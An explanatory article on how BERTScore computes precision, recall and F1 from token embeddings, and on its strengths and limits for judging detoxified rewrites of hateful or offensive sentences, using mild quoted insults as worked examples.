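# BERTScore for judging rewritten hateful text, and why it does not measure harm

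## What has to be judged when a hateful sentence is rewritten?

BERTScore is an automatic measure of how close two sentences are in meaning. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *BERTScore* for machine translation and image captioning, where evaluators compare a program's output with a sentence that a person wrote. Researchers have since used it for text detoxification, which is rewriting a toxic sentence so that it is no longer toxic but keeps its other content. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, list BERTScore among the popular ways to check that the rewrite keeps the original meaning.

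For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to write polite versions of more than 12,000 English sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments. One mild original was "so why would anyone believe this moron?", which a worker rewrote as "so why would anyone believe this person?" The rewrite removes the insult but keeps the doubt about the man's credibility. Replacing chosen words and leaving the rest alone, as this worker did, is called text substitution. The workers averaged only 1.36 changes per sentence, although nobody had told them to edit lightly. Another worker changed the ending to "somebody like him", which is also a fair rewrite, though it arguably keeps some of the contempt.

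### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Researchers use three terms inconsistently for what a rewrite should remove. Hate speech is the narrowest. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition of it as communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech.

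Offensive language is broader than hate speech. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reproduces the definition that goes with OLID, a 2019 dataset of labelled posts. That definition includes profanity, insults, threats and any veiled or direct offence, whether or not it relates to the target's identity.

Definitions of toxicity tend to focus on a comment's effect on a conversation. Perspective API is a service that scores comments for moderators. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. The service scores insult, profanity, threat and identity attack separately. Other researchers use toxicity as an umbrella term, which in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) covers hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. In that paper, hate speech always has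 a target, while toxic language can be aggressive swearing aimed at no group.

The main thing to judge before rewriting a hateful sentence is whether the harm is in particular words or in the claim itself. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, sampled about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a lexicon of hate words and had at least three people label each one. By majority vote, 5% were hate speech and 76% were merely offensive, so a list of bad words mostly catches swearing. It also misses hate. One tweet in the sample denied everyone outside a single ethnic and religious group the right to be alive in the United States, but it contained no slur, and the team's classifier labeled it neither hateful nor offensive. *SMARTER* (2025), which collects label definitions from several datasets, includes a definition of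 "implicit hate" for such cases, which is coded or indirect language that disparages people for a protected characteristic.

Text can also be obscene without being hateful. In *DETOXIFY-IT*, De Ruvo, Muti and colleagues (2025) found Italian posts that were full of obscenities but that annotators had labelled non-hateful, including one that admiringly called somebody a legend.

Much of the literature does not make clear which of these it means. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text and found that 23 had no definition, 71 borrowed an earlier one and 41 had their own. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that the field frequently conflates hate speech, harassment, profanity and incivility, which makes results hard to compare.

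Detoxification research mostly covers milder toxic language. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) restrict toxicity to vulgar or profane language and exclude deep insults and hate towards individuals or groups. Even so, their German annotators could detoxify only 1,103 of 3,521 candidate sentences. Logacheva and colleagues also left out sentences whose content is as offensive as their wording, such as a remark that a website is nothing but a bunch of racists. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a public competition in 15 languages, describes a Japanese annotator who went through 3,488 sentences to obtain 600 usable pairs. Most of the rejected sentences were toxic throughout.

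Published results on detoxification are therefore better evidence about swearing and insults than about hate. The invented sentence "Nobody from that country deserves to live on our street" has no rude word to replace, and a rewrite cannot remove its hostility without also removing its message. In this field, content preservation has to mean how far a rewrite keeps the meaning that was not meant to change, and somebody has to decide which meaning that is before any score can help. De Ruvo and colleagues suggest that detoxification suits profane and offensive language, and that a reasoned reply is often the better tool for severe hate.

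### Three criteria, and how to fail each one

Detoxification is a kind of style transfer, which means changing one attribute of a text and leaving the rest alone. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) named three aspects to check: how much the style has changed, whether the content has been preserved, and whether the output reads as if a person could have written it. For detoxification, this means checking whether the rewrite removes the toxicity, keeps the content, and is fluent. Human raters can judge all three. To score rewrites automatically, evaluators commonly use a toxicity classifier (a model that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic), a similarity measure such as BERTScore, and a separate measure of fluency.

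A rewrite can pass any two of these and fail the third. The original in the table below, "your types of examples are idiotic", comes from the ParaDetox test data.

| Rewrite | Toxicity removed | Content preserved | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your types of examples are idiotic. | no | yes | yes |
| Your types of examples are very interesting. | yes | no | yes |
| Your types examples of not good are. | yes | yes | no |
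| Your types of examples are not good. | yes | yes | yes |

The top row is a plain copy, and the scrambled sentence is invented. The other two are real system outputs. CondBERT, a 2021 system that replaces toxic words with ones a language model proposes, produced "very interesting", which turned a complaint into a compliment. A model that Logacheva and colleagues trained on their sentence pairs produced "not good". Deleting the insult gave "your types of examples are", which is ungrammatical and loses the complaint.

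Whole systems fail in the same ways. In the 2022 tests on ParaDetox, a baseline that returned every sentence unchanged had perfect similarity to the originals and 91% fluent output, but the classifier rated only 2% of its sentences non-toxic. A system that retrieved an existing clean sentence, meant to have a similar meaning, produced output that was 97% non-toxic and 86% fluent, but its similarity was only 0.36. Deleting swear words produced output that was 81% non-toxic with a similarity of 0.93, but only 64% of it was fluent.

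That 0.93 overstates how well deletion preserves content. In a sample of 200 sentences, human assessors accepted the content of 44.5% of the versions made by deletion. Like BERTScore, the similarity measure used here compared embeddings, and it scored a sentence too highly when one important word had been removed.

Averaging the three scores can hide this kind of failure. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, points out that a rewrite on a completely different topic can still get an acceptable overall score if its toxicity is near zero and its fluency is high.

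### Why counting shared words is a poor test of content

Programs process a sentence as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model BERT splits a word that is not in its vocabulary into shorter strings that are, so "moronic" might become "moron" and "ic". The simplest way to compare two sentences is to count the tokens they share.

BLEU, long the most common metric in machine translation, does this with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n it computes a precision:

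precision for n = (n-grams of the output that also occur in the comparison sentence) ÷ (all n-grams of the output)

Evaluators usually compute precision for n from 1 to 4 and take the geometric mean of the four precisions. Each n-gram in the comparison sentence counts as a match at most once, and very short outputs incur a penalty. Evaluators normally pool the counts over a whole test set.

The moron sentence has seven words, not counting the question mark. After the change to "person", the rewrite shares 6 of 7 single words with the original, 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 runs of four. The geometric mean of these fractions is about 0.81. Using "genius" or "umbrella" instead of "person" also gives 0.81, because BLEU detects that a word has changed but doesn't measure what the new word means.

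The position of a changed word affects BLEU more than it should. Another invented example replaces "stupid" with "unwise" in "I think the stupid plan will fail". Every run of four words includes the changed one, so none match and the unsmoothed score is zero. Smoothed versions of BLEU avoid the zero but still count the synonym as a mismatch.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "people like foreign cars". A good paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", shares only one word with it. "People like visiting places abroad" is about something else but gets a higher BLEU score because it shares two consecutive words. METEOR, which also accepts word stems and listed synonyms, also scores the wrong sentence higher in this example.

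BLEU's penalty for changed wording is a bigger problem in detoxification than in translation, because the task requires rewording. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* argues that comparing output with input using BLEU penalises the changes the system was supposed to make. The problem remains when the output is compared with a clean version written by a person. In the ParaDetox tests, unchanged toxic sentences scored 53.86 BLEU (out of 100) against the human versions, while CondBERT, which removed most of the toxicity, scored 42.45.

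### Comparing meanings as directions

BERTScore replaces exact matching with graded matching by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers. Older language technology stored one vector per word, whereas a contextual embedding is a vector for a token that depends on the sentence around it. The sentences "That is a man with a dog" and "That man is a dog", from *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, show why this helps with insults. With one fixed vector per word, "dog" has the same vector in both. A model such as BERT computes the vector afresh each time by repeatedly mixing in information from the other tokens, so the two vectors for "dog" differ. The model learns to do this from large amounts of ordinary text, typically by predicting hidden words.

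To compare two embeddings, BERTScore uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the invented vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (6, 8) give 1, because they point the same way and length doesn't affect the result. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

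Some metrics represent each sentence as a single vector and compare the two vectors by cosine similarity. BERTScore instead matches each token with the most similar token in the other sentence, so a well-chosen synonym can get most of the score that an identical word would.

### Closeness to the original, or to a human reference

A similarity score compares two sentences. Evaluators of detoxification can compare the rewrite with the original or with a human reference, which is a non-toxic version of the original written by a person. Dan and colleagues report that researchers use BERTScore for both comparisons, and a high score means something different in each.

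Comparing a rewrite with the original needs no human labour, so it is the only option for a system that handles new sentences in live use. But a rewrite that changes nothing gets the best possible score. Good rewrites have to differ from the original, and on ParaDetox the human versions averaged a similarity of only 0.77 to the sentences they replaced. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, argue that this comparison works badly when a sentence needs substantial rewording, because the metric cannot detect whether different words carry the same content.

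A human reference shows one person's acceptable rewrite, but others may be just as good. ParaDetox workers rewrote a remark that a ham sandwich is "the good sh\*t" as "the good thing", "the bomb" and "good". The ParaDetox test set has only one reference per sentence, so comparing rewrites with it will lower some scores just because the rewrite uses a different acceptable wording. A score based only on the reference also ignores what the original said.

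Recent evaluations compare the rewrite with both the original sentence and a human reference. Wang reports word overlap with each separately, and for the better version of the AMEND system it was 0.81 with the original and 0.76 with the reference. The 2025 competition combined the two comparisons into one score. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), a paper on one of the entries, gives the weights as 0.4 for similarity to the original and 0.6 for similarity to the reference.

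As a rough illustration, suppose the human reference has a similarity of 0.77 to the original. If only similarity to the original counts, an unchanged toxic copy scores 1 and the human reference scores 0.77. Under the weighted formula, the copy scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.77 = 0.86 and the human reference scores 0.4 × 0.77 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.91. The weighting correctly ranks the human reference above the toxic copy, but only by 0.05.

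BERTScore's terms can make it unclear which comparison a paper has made. The score compares a "candidate" with a "reference", terms taken from translation, where the reference is an example of a good translation. When evaluators compare a rewrite with its source, the hateful original is the reference, so a high score means the rewrite is close to the hateful sentence.

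## How does BERTScore turn two sentences into a precision, a recall and an F1?

BERTScore uses token embeddings to match each token in one sentence with the most similar token in the other. Recall is the average similarity of these matches over the original's tokens, precision is the average over the rewrite's tokens, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. BERTScore needs no training of its own because the embeddings come from an existing language model.

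### The grid and the three formulas

In an invented example, the original is "these people are vermin" and the rewrite is "these people are a nuisance". The program first splits both into tokens, using the chosen language model's tokenizer. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. A real tokenizer may break "vermin" into pieces, and each piece then gets its own embedding and match, so a word in three pieces counts three times in the average.

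The model then processes each sentence separately and produces a vector for every token. BERTScore scales these vectors to length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. It computes this cosine between each token in the original (rows) and each token in the rewrite (columns). The similarities below are invented.

| | these | people | are | a | nuisance |
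|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **these** | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| **people** | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| **are** | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **vermin** | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The two copies of "these" score 0.97 and not 1 because the sentences end differently, which changes the embeddings slightly.

For each token, the program takes the highest value in its row or column. The best match for "vermin" is "nuisance", at 0.70. The word "a" has no counterpart in the original, but the program still matches it with "are", at 0.60. This is called greedy matching because the program picks the best match for each token, even if another token already has the same match.

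Write x₁ to xₘ for the embeddings of the original's m tokens, and y₁ to yₙ for those of the rewrite's n tokens. Then:

recall: R = (1 ÷ m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision: P = (1 ÷ n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Here "max" means the highest value, along a row for recall and down a column for precision, and Σ means the sum over all the tokens. For the example:

R = (0.97 + 0.96 + 0.95 + 0.70) ÷ 4 = 0.895

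P = (0.97 + 0.96 + 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.70) ÷ 5 = 0.836

F1 = 2 × 0.836 × 0.895 ÷ (0.836 + 0.895) ≈ 0.864

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower value when the two are very different. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.2 and 1 is 0.33, while their ordinary average is 0.6. Here precision and recall are close, so F1 is almost the same as their ordinary average.

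Precision falls when the rewrite adds something the original lacks, and recall falls when the rewrite leaves something out. If a system deletes "vermin" and the other similarities stay the same, the remaining fragment, "these people are", has a precision of 0.96. The best remaining match for "vermin" is "people", at 0.64, so recall is 0.88. The fragment's F1 is 0.918, which is higher than the F1 of the complete sentence about a nuisance.

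Swapping the two sentences exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation because it agreed reliably with human ratings across their tests.

### Greedy or optimal matching

Greedy matching lets several tokens share a partner, as "are" and "a" do in the grid. Optimal matching instead chooses all the pairings together to get the best total, and limits how much any one token can be used.

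In an invented example, a rewrite has tokens A and B, and the original has tokens C and D. The similarities are 0.90 for A and C, 0.80 for A and D, 0.85 for B and C, and 0.50 for B and D. Greedy matching pairs both A and B with C, which gives a precision of 0.875. If each token can be used only once, the best matching pairs A with D and B with C, which averages 0.825. The greedy average can never be lower than the one-to-one average, because it uses each rewrite token's highest similarity.

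BERTScore's greedy matching can count the same word of the original towards precision several times. Optimal matching prevents this, which seems fairer. MoverScore, a rival metric from 2019, applies optimal matching to contextual embeddings. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on translations into English, using the same BERT model. Greedy matching agreed better with human ratings for six of seven language pairs, and for four of the seven when they added MoverScore's other refinements to both methods.

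Zhang and colleagues were testing their own metric, but Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) also found little difference in an independent check, *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*. They reran BERTScore, MoverScore and a third metric that uses a complicated alignment. With the same underlying model, BERTScore and MoverScore tied on the 2017 translation data, and the three metrics performed similarly overall. Using a BERT model with extra training in judging whether one sentence follows from another seemed to matter more than the matching method. These tests used mostly translations, so they don't settle which method is better for rewritten insults, but they give no reason to prefer the more complicated one.

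### Giving rare words more weight

Plain averaging counts "are" as heavily as "vermin". BERTScore has an optional correction called inverse document frequency (idf), which gives a token more weight if it occurs in few sentences. With M sentences in the reference slot, the weight of a token w is:

idf(w) = −log(number of those sentences that contain w ÷ M)

A token that occurs in every sentence gets a weight of zero. Recall becomes a weighted average:

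R = Σᵢ [idf(xᵢ) × maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)] ÷ Σᵢ idf(xᵢ)

Precision uses the weights of the rewrite's tokens in the same way. A rewrite can contain a token that occurs in none of the M sentences, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so implementations add one to both M and the count of sentences containing the token. *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, from a short reimplementation of the metric called modern-bert-score, uses log((M + 1) ÷ (count + 1)).

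In an invented test set of 999 originals, 99 contain "these", 49 contain "people", 249 contain "are" and one contains "vermin". The weights of these words are about 2.30, 3.00, 1.39 and 6.21, respectively. "Vermin" therefore has nearly half of the total weight, and weighting lowers recall from 0.895 to 0.835.

Now suppose 199 of the 999 originals contain "vermin". Its weight falls to 1.61 and recall rises to 0.911, which is higher than with no weighting. So in detoxification, when the originals are in the reference slot, an insult that is common among them counts for little. The weighted score for a pair of sentences also depends on what else is in the test set.

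Zhang and colleagues found that idf weighting clearly helped with image captions but only sometimes helped with translation, and then only slightly. They left it out of most of their experiments. They warn in their software's documentation that the weights become inaccurate when there are few reference sentences, so a live system that handles one post at a time could use idf only with weights taken from a fixed collection of text.

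### The choice of model and layer

The formulas work with any model that produces contextual embeddings, but the scores depend heavily on the model chosen. For English, Zhang and colleagues mainly used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that keeps BERT's basic design but improves its training.

Each layer of such a model mixes more context into the vectors from the layer below, so a token has a different embedding at each layer. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose F1 scores agreed best with human ratings of machine translations from 2016.

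| Model | Number of layers | Layer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (uncased) | 12 | 9 |
| BERT-large (uncased) | 24 | 18 |
| Multilingual BERT | 12 | 9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 10 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 17 |
| XLNet-large | 24 | 7 |

Agreement with the ratings dropped significantly in the final layers of the models tested, probably because those layers specialise in predicting words. Layer 17 was chosen by tuning on translations, so a different layer could be best for comparing an insult with its polite version.

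The package uses RoBERTa-large by default for English, separate BERT models for Chinese and Turkish, and multilingual BERT for most other languages. Its documentation recommends a newer model, DeBERTa-xlarge with extra training on sentence inference, for the best agreement with human ratings. But if a paper on English text reports BERTScore without naming the model, its scores probably come from the default, RoBERTa-large at layer 17. With this model, the package also cuts off any text after 510 tokens, which can affect long posts.

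### Why unrelated sentences score about 0.83

In practice, raw scores for two unrelated sentences are well above 0, even though cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the metric's authors, reports that scores from RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95.

The main cause is that the model's vectors all point in roughly the same direction. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. It was 0.13 for Word2Vec, an older system with one fixed vector per word, and about 0.75 for the last layer of RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa. Two of the 768 numbers in each RoBERTa-base vector accounted for more than 90% of RoBERTa-base's average.

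Timkey and van Schijndel call these "rogue dimensions", whose values are far from zero for tokens in general and therefore dominate the cosine. For example, the made-up vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99 ÷ 101 = 0.98 because the first number is large in both. The second numbers alone, 1 and −1, would give a cosine of −1.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found the same pattern for whole sentences by averaging each sentence's token vectors into one vector and comparing random pairs. The mean cosine was 0.954 for RoBERTa-base and 0.549 for BERT-base, but only 0.018 for all-MiniLM-L6, a small model trained to compare sentences. For the nine models whose vectors were most concentrated in a few directions, removing the ten strongest directions made cosine similarity agree better with the datasets' labels. The shared directions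 therefore hide differences in meaning as well as raising every score.

Greedy matching raises BERTScore further, because the score averages each token's best match, and the best of several values is at least as high as their average. Even unrelated sentences usually share a full stop and a few words such as "the", which match well.

### Rescaling from a baseline

To spread the scores out, Zhang and colleagues estimated what unrelated sentences typically get. They paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, computed BERTScore for each pair and took the average as the baseline b. The paper gives the number of pairs as one million, while the later note describes a million sentences grouped into half a million pairs. The rescaled score is:

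rescaled score = (score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

This turns b into 0 and leaves 1 as 1. Each combination of language, model and layer has separate baselines for precision, recall and F1.

Anyone who has both versions of a score can work out b by rearranging the formula:

b = (score − rescaled score) ÷ (1 − rescaled score)

In the paper's appendix, one German-to-English translation system has a raw F1 of 0.9433 and a rescaled F1 of 0.6642, which puts the baseline b at 0.831. The appendix text names BERT-base as the model, but a footnote gives the settings for RoBERTa-large at layer 17. Output from the published code suggests that the footnote is right, because the package documentation shows a raw F1 of 0.9593 and a rescaled F1 of 0.7590 for its sample files with those settings, which also gives 0.831. The baselines for precision and recall work out at 0.8315. An example in the rescaling note implies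 a slightly different value, 0.838, possibly from an earlier version of the baseline.

Applied to the "nuisance" example, these baselines give:

| | Raw | Baseline | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.836 | 0.8315 | 0.03 |
| Recall | 0.895 | 0.8315 | 0.38 |
| F1 | 0.864 | 0.831 | 0.20 |

The package rescales F1 directly. The harmonic mean of the rescaled precision and recall would be 0.05, so a reader cannot use it to check the rescaled F1.

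A rescaled score of 0.20 looks low for sentences that share three words, partly because the similarities are invented. With RoBERTa-large, the best matches between random sentences average about 0.83, so 0.60 and 0.70 would be unusually poor matches. The real score for this pair is probably higher.

Raw and rescaled scores are on different scales, and comparing them directly can reverse a ranking. If one paper reports a raw F1 of 0.86 and another a rescaled F1 of 0.76, both from RoBERTa-large, the second result is better, because 0.76 rescaled corresponds to 0.96 raw. Rescaling also makes small differences look larger, since a raw gap of 0.01 becomes about 0.06. A raw F1 threshold of 0.85 is only 0.11 on the rescaled scale, so a system that accepts any rewrite above it may be less strict than it sounds.

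Raw scores from different models are not comparable. The paper's English-to-German results imply a baseline of about 0.615 for multilingual BERT on German text. With that baseline, a raw score of 0.87 rescales to 0.66, while the same raw score from RoBERTa-large on English rescales to 0.23.

Within one setup, rescaling only makes scores easier to read. It doesn't change which rewrite scores higher or how well the scores correlate with human ratings. Some rescaled scores are negative because b is an average and many random pairs score below it. A rescaled score of zero means two sentences are about as similar as two random ones from the web, which is a much lower bar than keeping the original's meaning.

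### Several references

When a sentence has several human references, BERTScore compares the rewrite with each and keeps the highest score. This suits detoxification because the ParaDetox workers often found different but equally good wordings, and a rewrite only needs to be close to one of them.

Without idf weighting, adding a reference can raise a score but never lower it, so results from test sets with different numbers of references are not directly comparable. Evaluators should also keep the original hateful text out of the references, because otherwise an unchanged copy would score 1.

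### What a paper has to report

The package prints a code with each result, which begins `roberta-large_L17_no-idf` under the default English settings. The full code records the model, the layer, whether idf was on, the versions of the package and of the library that runs the model, and whether the scores are rescaled. Zhang and colleagues ask users to publish this code, an idea they took from sacreBLEU, a tool for computing BLEU in a standard way. Unclear settings had also been a problem for BLEU. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) tried to work out the settings behind seven well-cited papers and found them wholly or partly unclear in four.

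The code does help. Chen and colleagues came within about 0.003 of the published correlations between BERTScore and human ratings. They noted that the two rival metrics had no such code, which made their results harder to reproduce. But many papers omit such details. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and found that 66% of the papers from one and 57% from the other gave no implementation details for their metrics. These figures cover all automatic metrics, of which BERTScore was among the most common.

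The score also depends on the software, because programs that compute BERTScore have different defaults. Idf weighting is off by default in Zhang and colleagues' package and in the version from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. It is on by default in the SpeechBrain toolkit's version (de Langen, 2024, *Source code for speechbrain.utils.bertscore*).

The programs also differ in how they treat the special tokens that BERT and RoBERTa add to the start and end of every text. The mbrs library, which calls the matching function from Zhang and colleagues' package, gives these tokens zero weight in the average. According to de Langen, an ordinary word can still match a special token in the original package. The SpeechBrain version blocks such matches by default, and modern-bert-score removes the special tokens before matching. The difference only affects words whose best match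 would be a special token, so it is most likely to matter for a word with no good counterpart, such as an insult that the rewrite deleted.

Smaller details can also change the scores. According to the package documentation, the faster version of a model's tokenizer gives different results, and double spaces create extra tokens in RoBERTa.

The printed code leaves out several things that a paper on detoxification needs to state:

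- whether the rewrite was compared with the original or with a human reference, and how many references there were
- whether the reported number is precision, recall or F1
- which sentences the idf weights came from, if idf was on
- how the text was cleaned, including whether masked insults kept their asterisks, since a masked word and its full spelling produce different tokens

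## Why is BERTScore a reasonable way to compare a rewrite with its original?

"Consumers prefer imported cars" should score higher as a rewrite of "people like foreign cars" than "people like visiting places abroad" does, but BLEU and METEOR rank them the other way round. BERTScore can rank them correctly because it gives partial credit for close words, such as "imported" for "foreign" and "consumers" for "people". The sentence about visiting places abroad matches "people" and "like" exactly, but has nothing close to "cars".

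Replacing part of a text is a smaller case of the same problem. BLEU treats "person" and "umbrella" alike as replacements for "moron", but a metric that gives partial credit should score "person" higher.

BERTScore is also fast. Zhang and colleagues scored a test set of 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds on a graphics card from 2017, compared with 5.4 seconds for BLEU. The multilingual BERT model covers 104 languages, although they found its scores less stable for languages with little training text.

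### Agreement with people on translations

Zhang and colleagues tested the metric mainly on the 2018 data from WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. The data contained the output of 149 translation systems in 14 language directions, human reference translations, and people's judgements of the output. They had chosen which model layers to use based on 2016 data, so the 2018 results were a separate test, though of the same task.

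For single sentences, they measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at pairs of competing translations:

tau = (pairs that the metric and people rank the same way − pairs that they rank in opposite ways) ÷ (all pairs)

For German to English, BERTScore's F1 scored 0.550 on agreement with people and BLEU scored 0.415. If ties are ignored, F1 agreed with people on about 78% of the pairs and BLEU on about 71%. F1 scored higher than BLEU in all 14 translation directions. For translations into English, it also beat RUSE, a metric trained on human ratings, in every language. But agreement was sometimes low. For Chinese to English, F1 scored only 0.264, which means it agreed with people on about 63% of pairs, while guessing would agree on half.

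The advantage was much smaller for whole systems. When the researchers averaged each German-to-English system's scores, BLEU had a correlation of 0.971 with human ratings, and F1 had 0.999. For the five systems that translated from Turkish to English, F1 did worse than BLEU (0.499 against 0.657). BERTScore's gains were therefore mostly on single sentences, which suits a rewriting system because it has to accept or reject one rewrite at a time.

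### Pairs that share their words but not their meaning

A bad substitution can leave nearly every word in place and still change the meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar difficulty with two sets of question pairs, QQP and PAWS. QQP contains pairs from the website Quora, some of which are duplicates and others related but different questions. PAWS contains pairs made by swapping words, as in "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York".

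The measure here was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of true paraphrases scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that differs in meaning. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| BERT classifier trained on QQP | 0.963 | 0.351 |
| BERT classifier trained on QQP and PAWS | not reported | 0.831 |

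BLEU fell almost to chance on the swapped pairs because swapping words leaves most of the n-grams intact. BERTScore fell less because a token's embedding depends partly on its position and neighbours. The classifier trained only on QQP did worse than chance on PAWS, so training on ordinary paraphrases did not prepare it for swapped words. With a score of 0.685, BERTScore still ranked the wrong pair first in nearly a third of comparisons, and a classifier trained on swapped examples did clearly better.

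This experiment is the closest of the original ones to comparing a rewrite with its source. The researchers used the first question as the reference and the second as the candidate, although neither is a model answer for the other.

### What precision and recall add for a substitution

F1 alone does not show what kind of edit a system made. Suppose the original is "your idiotic plan will fail", identical words match at 1, "idiotic" and "flawed" match at 0.80, and a word with no counterpart has a best match of 0.60.

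| Rewrite | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| your flawed plan will fail | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| your plan will fail | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| your flawed plan will fail and waste money | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The swap lowers precision and recall equally, the deletion lowers only recall, and the added accusation mainly lowers precision. The first two rewrites have the same F1 to two decimal places, although only one keeps a criticism of the plan.

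If a system is only supposed to replace words, a clear gap between precision and recall suggests that it has also cut or added text. Small gaps are weaker evidence, because they can also arise when the tokenizer splits an insult into more pieces than its replacement.

Human ratings of shortened sentences support this reading, at least for recall. In *A Dataset and Evaluation Metrics for Abstractive Compression of Sentences*, Toutanova, Brockett and colleagues (2016) asked workers to shorten brief texts by at least a quarter while keeping their meaning. They also ran four automatic systems on the same task, and raters scored the output of these systems from 1 to 3 for meaning and for grammar. Zhang and colleagues later computed BERTScore on this data, using the workers' versions as references, as in the earlier set-up. The table gives the Pearson correlations with the ratings, where 1 is perfect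 agreement and 0 is none.

| | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| BLEU | 0.46 | 0.13 |

Recall tracked meaning best, probably because a system that drops an important phrase leaves part of the reference without a good match. Precision tracked grammar best, perhaps because garbled words in the output have no good match in the reference.

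The link between recall and meaning is better established than the link between precision and grammar. Toutanova and colleagues had already found it with metrics that count shared word pairs. Their best recall score correlated with meaning at 0.59, and their best precision score at 0.36. Precision had no similar advantage for grammar in their tests. The systems' average meaning ratings ranged from 1.14 to 2.28, while the workers' own versions averaged 2.78. These correlations therefore come largely from output with obvious faults, whereas a careful substitution would differ from its original in subtler ways.

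Image captions gave a more extreme result. The data came from 12 systems in a 2015 captioning contest, with about five human reference captions for each image. Across the systems, recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human one, compared with 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges wanted a caption to cover the main objects in the picture. A caption can do that and still mention details that are missing from the references, which lowers its precision.

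The BERTScore paper's advice to use F1 comes from translation, where adding content is as much an error as omitting it. F1 is a sensible default for rewrites too, since a polite version should not contain new claims. But the captioning results show that F1 can obscure a useful recall score by combining it with a useless precision score, so it is safer to report precision, recall and F1.

### Errors that BERTScore misses

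Zhang and colleagues also looked for sentences on which the metric and people disagreed. They ranked 560 German-to-English translations from 2016 by similarity to the reference, with 1 as the most similar, once by human score and once by BERTScore. These are some of the largest disagreements, with the sentences shortened:

| Reference | Translation | Rank by people | Rank by BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
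| lack of knowledge of the German language | lack of knowledge of English | 558 | 131 |
| On Monday night Hungary closed its border | in the night of Tuesday | 413 | 135 |
| His car was still running in the driveway | His car was still in the driveway | 299 | 49 |
| about 5ft 11in tall | about 1,80 metres in size | 124 | 551 |
| the majority of staff are men | the men predominate among the staff | 77 | 525 |
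| multiple variables at play | several variables play a role | 30 | 446 |

The first two translations contain factual errors, which Zhang and colleagues say are difficult for BERTScore to detect. "German" and "English" probably have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, and the same is probably true of weekday names. People ranked the translation with the wrong language third from last, while BERTScore ranked it in the top quarter. BLEU didn't reliably catch these errors either, since it ranked the Tuesday translation 55th. The translation missing "running" otherwise matches exactly.

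In the last three rows, the translations are acceptable, but BERTScore ranks them low. One requires converting feet to metres, and the others rearrange the whole sentence.

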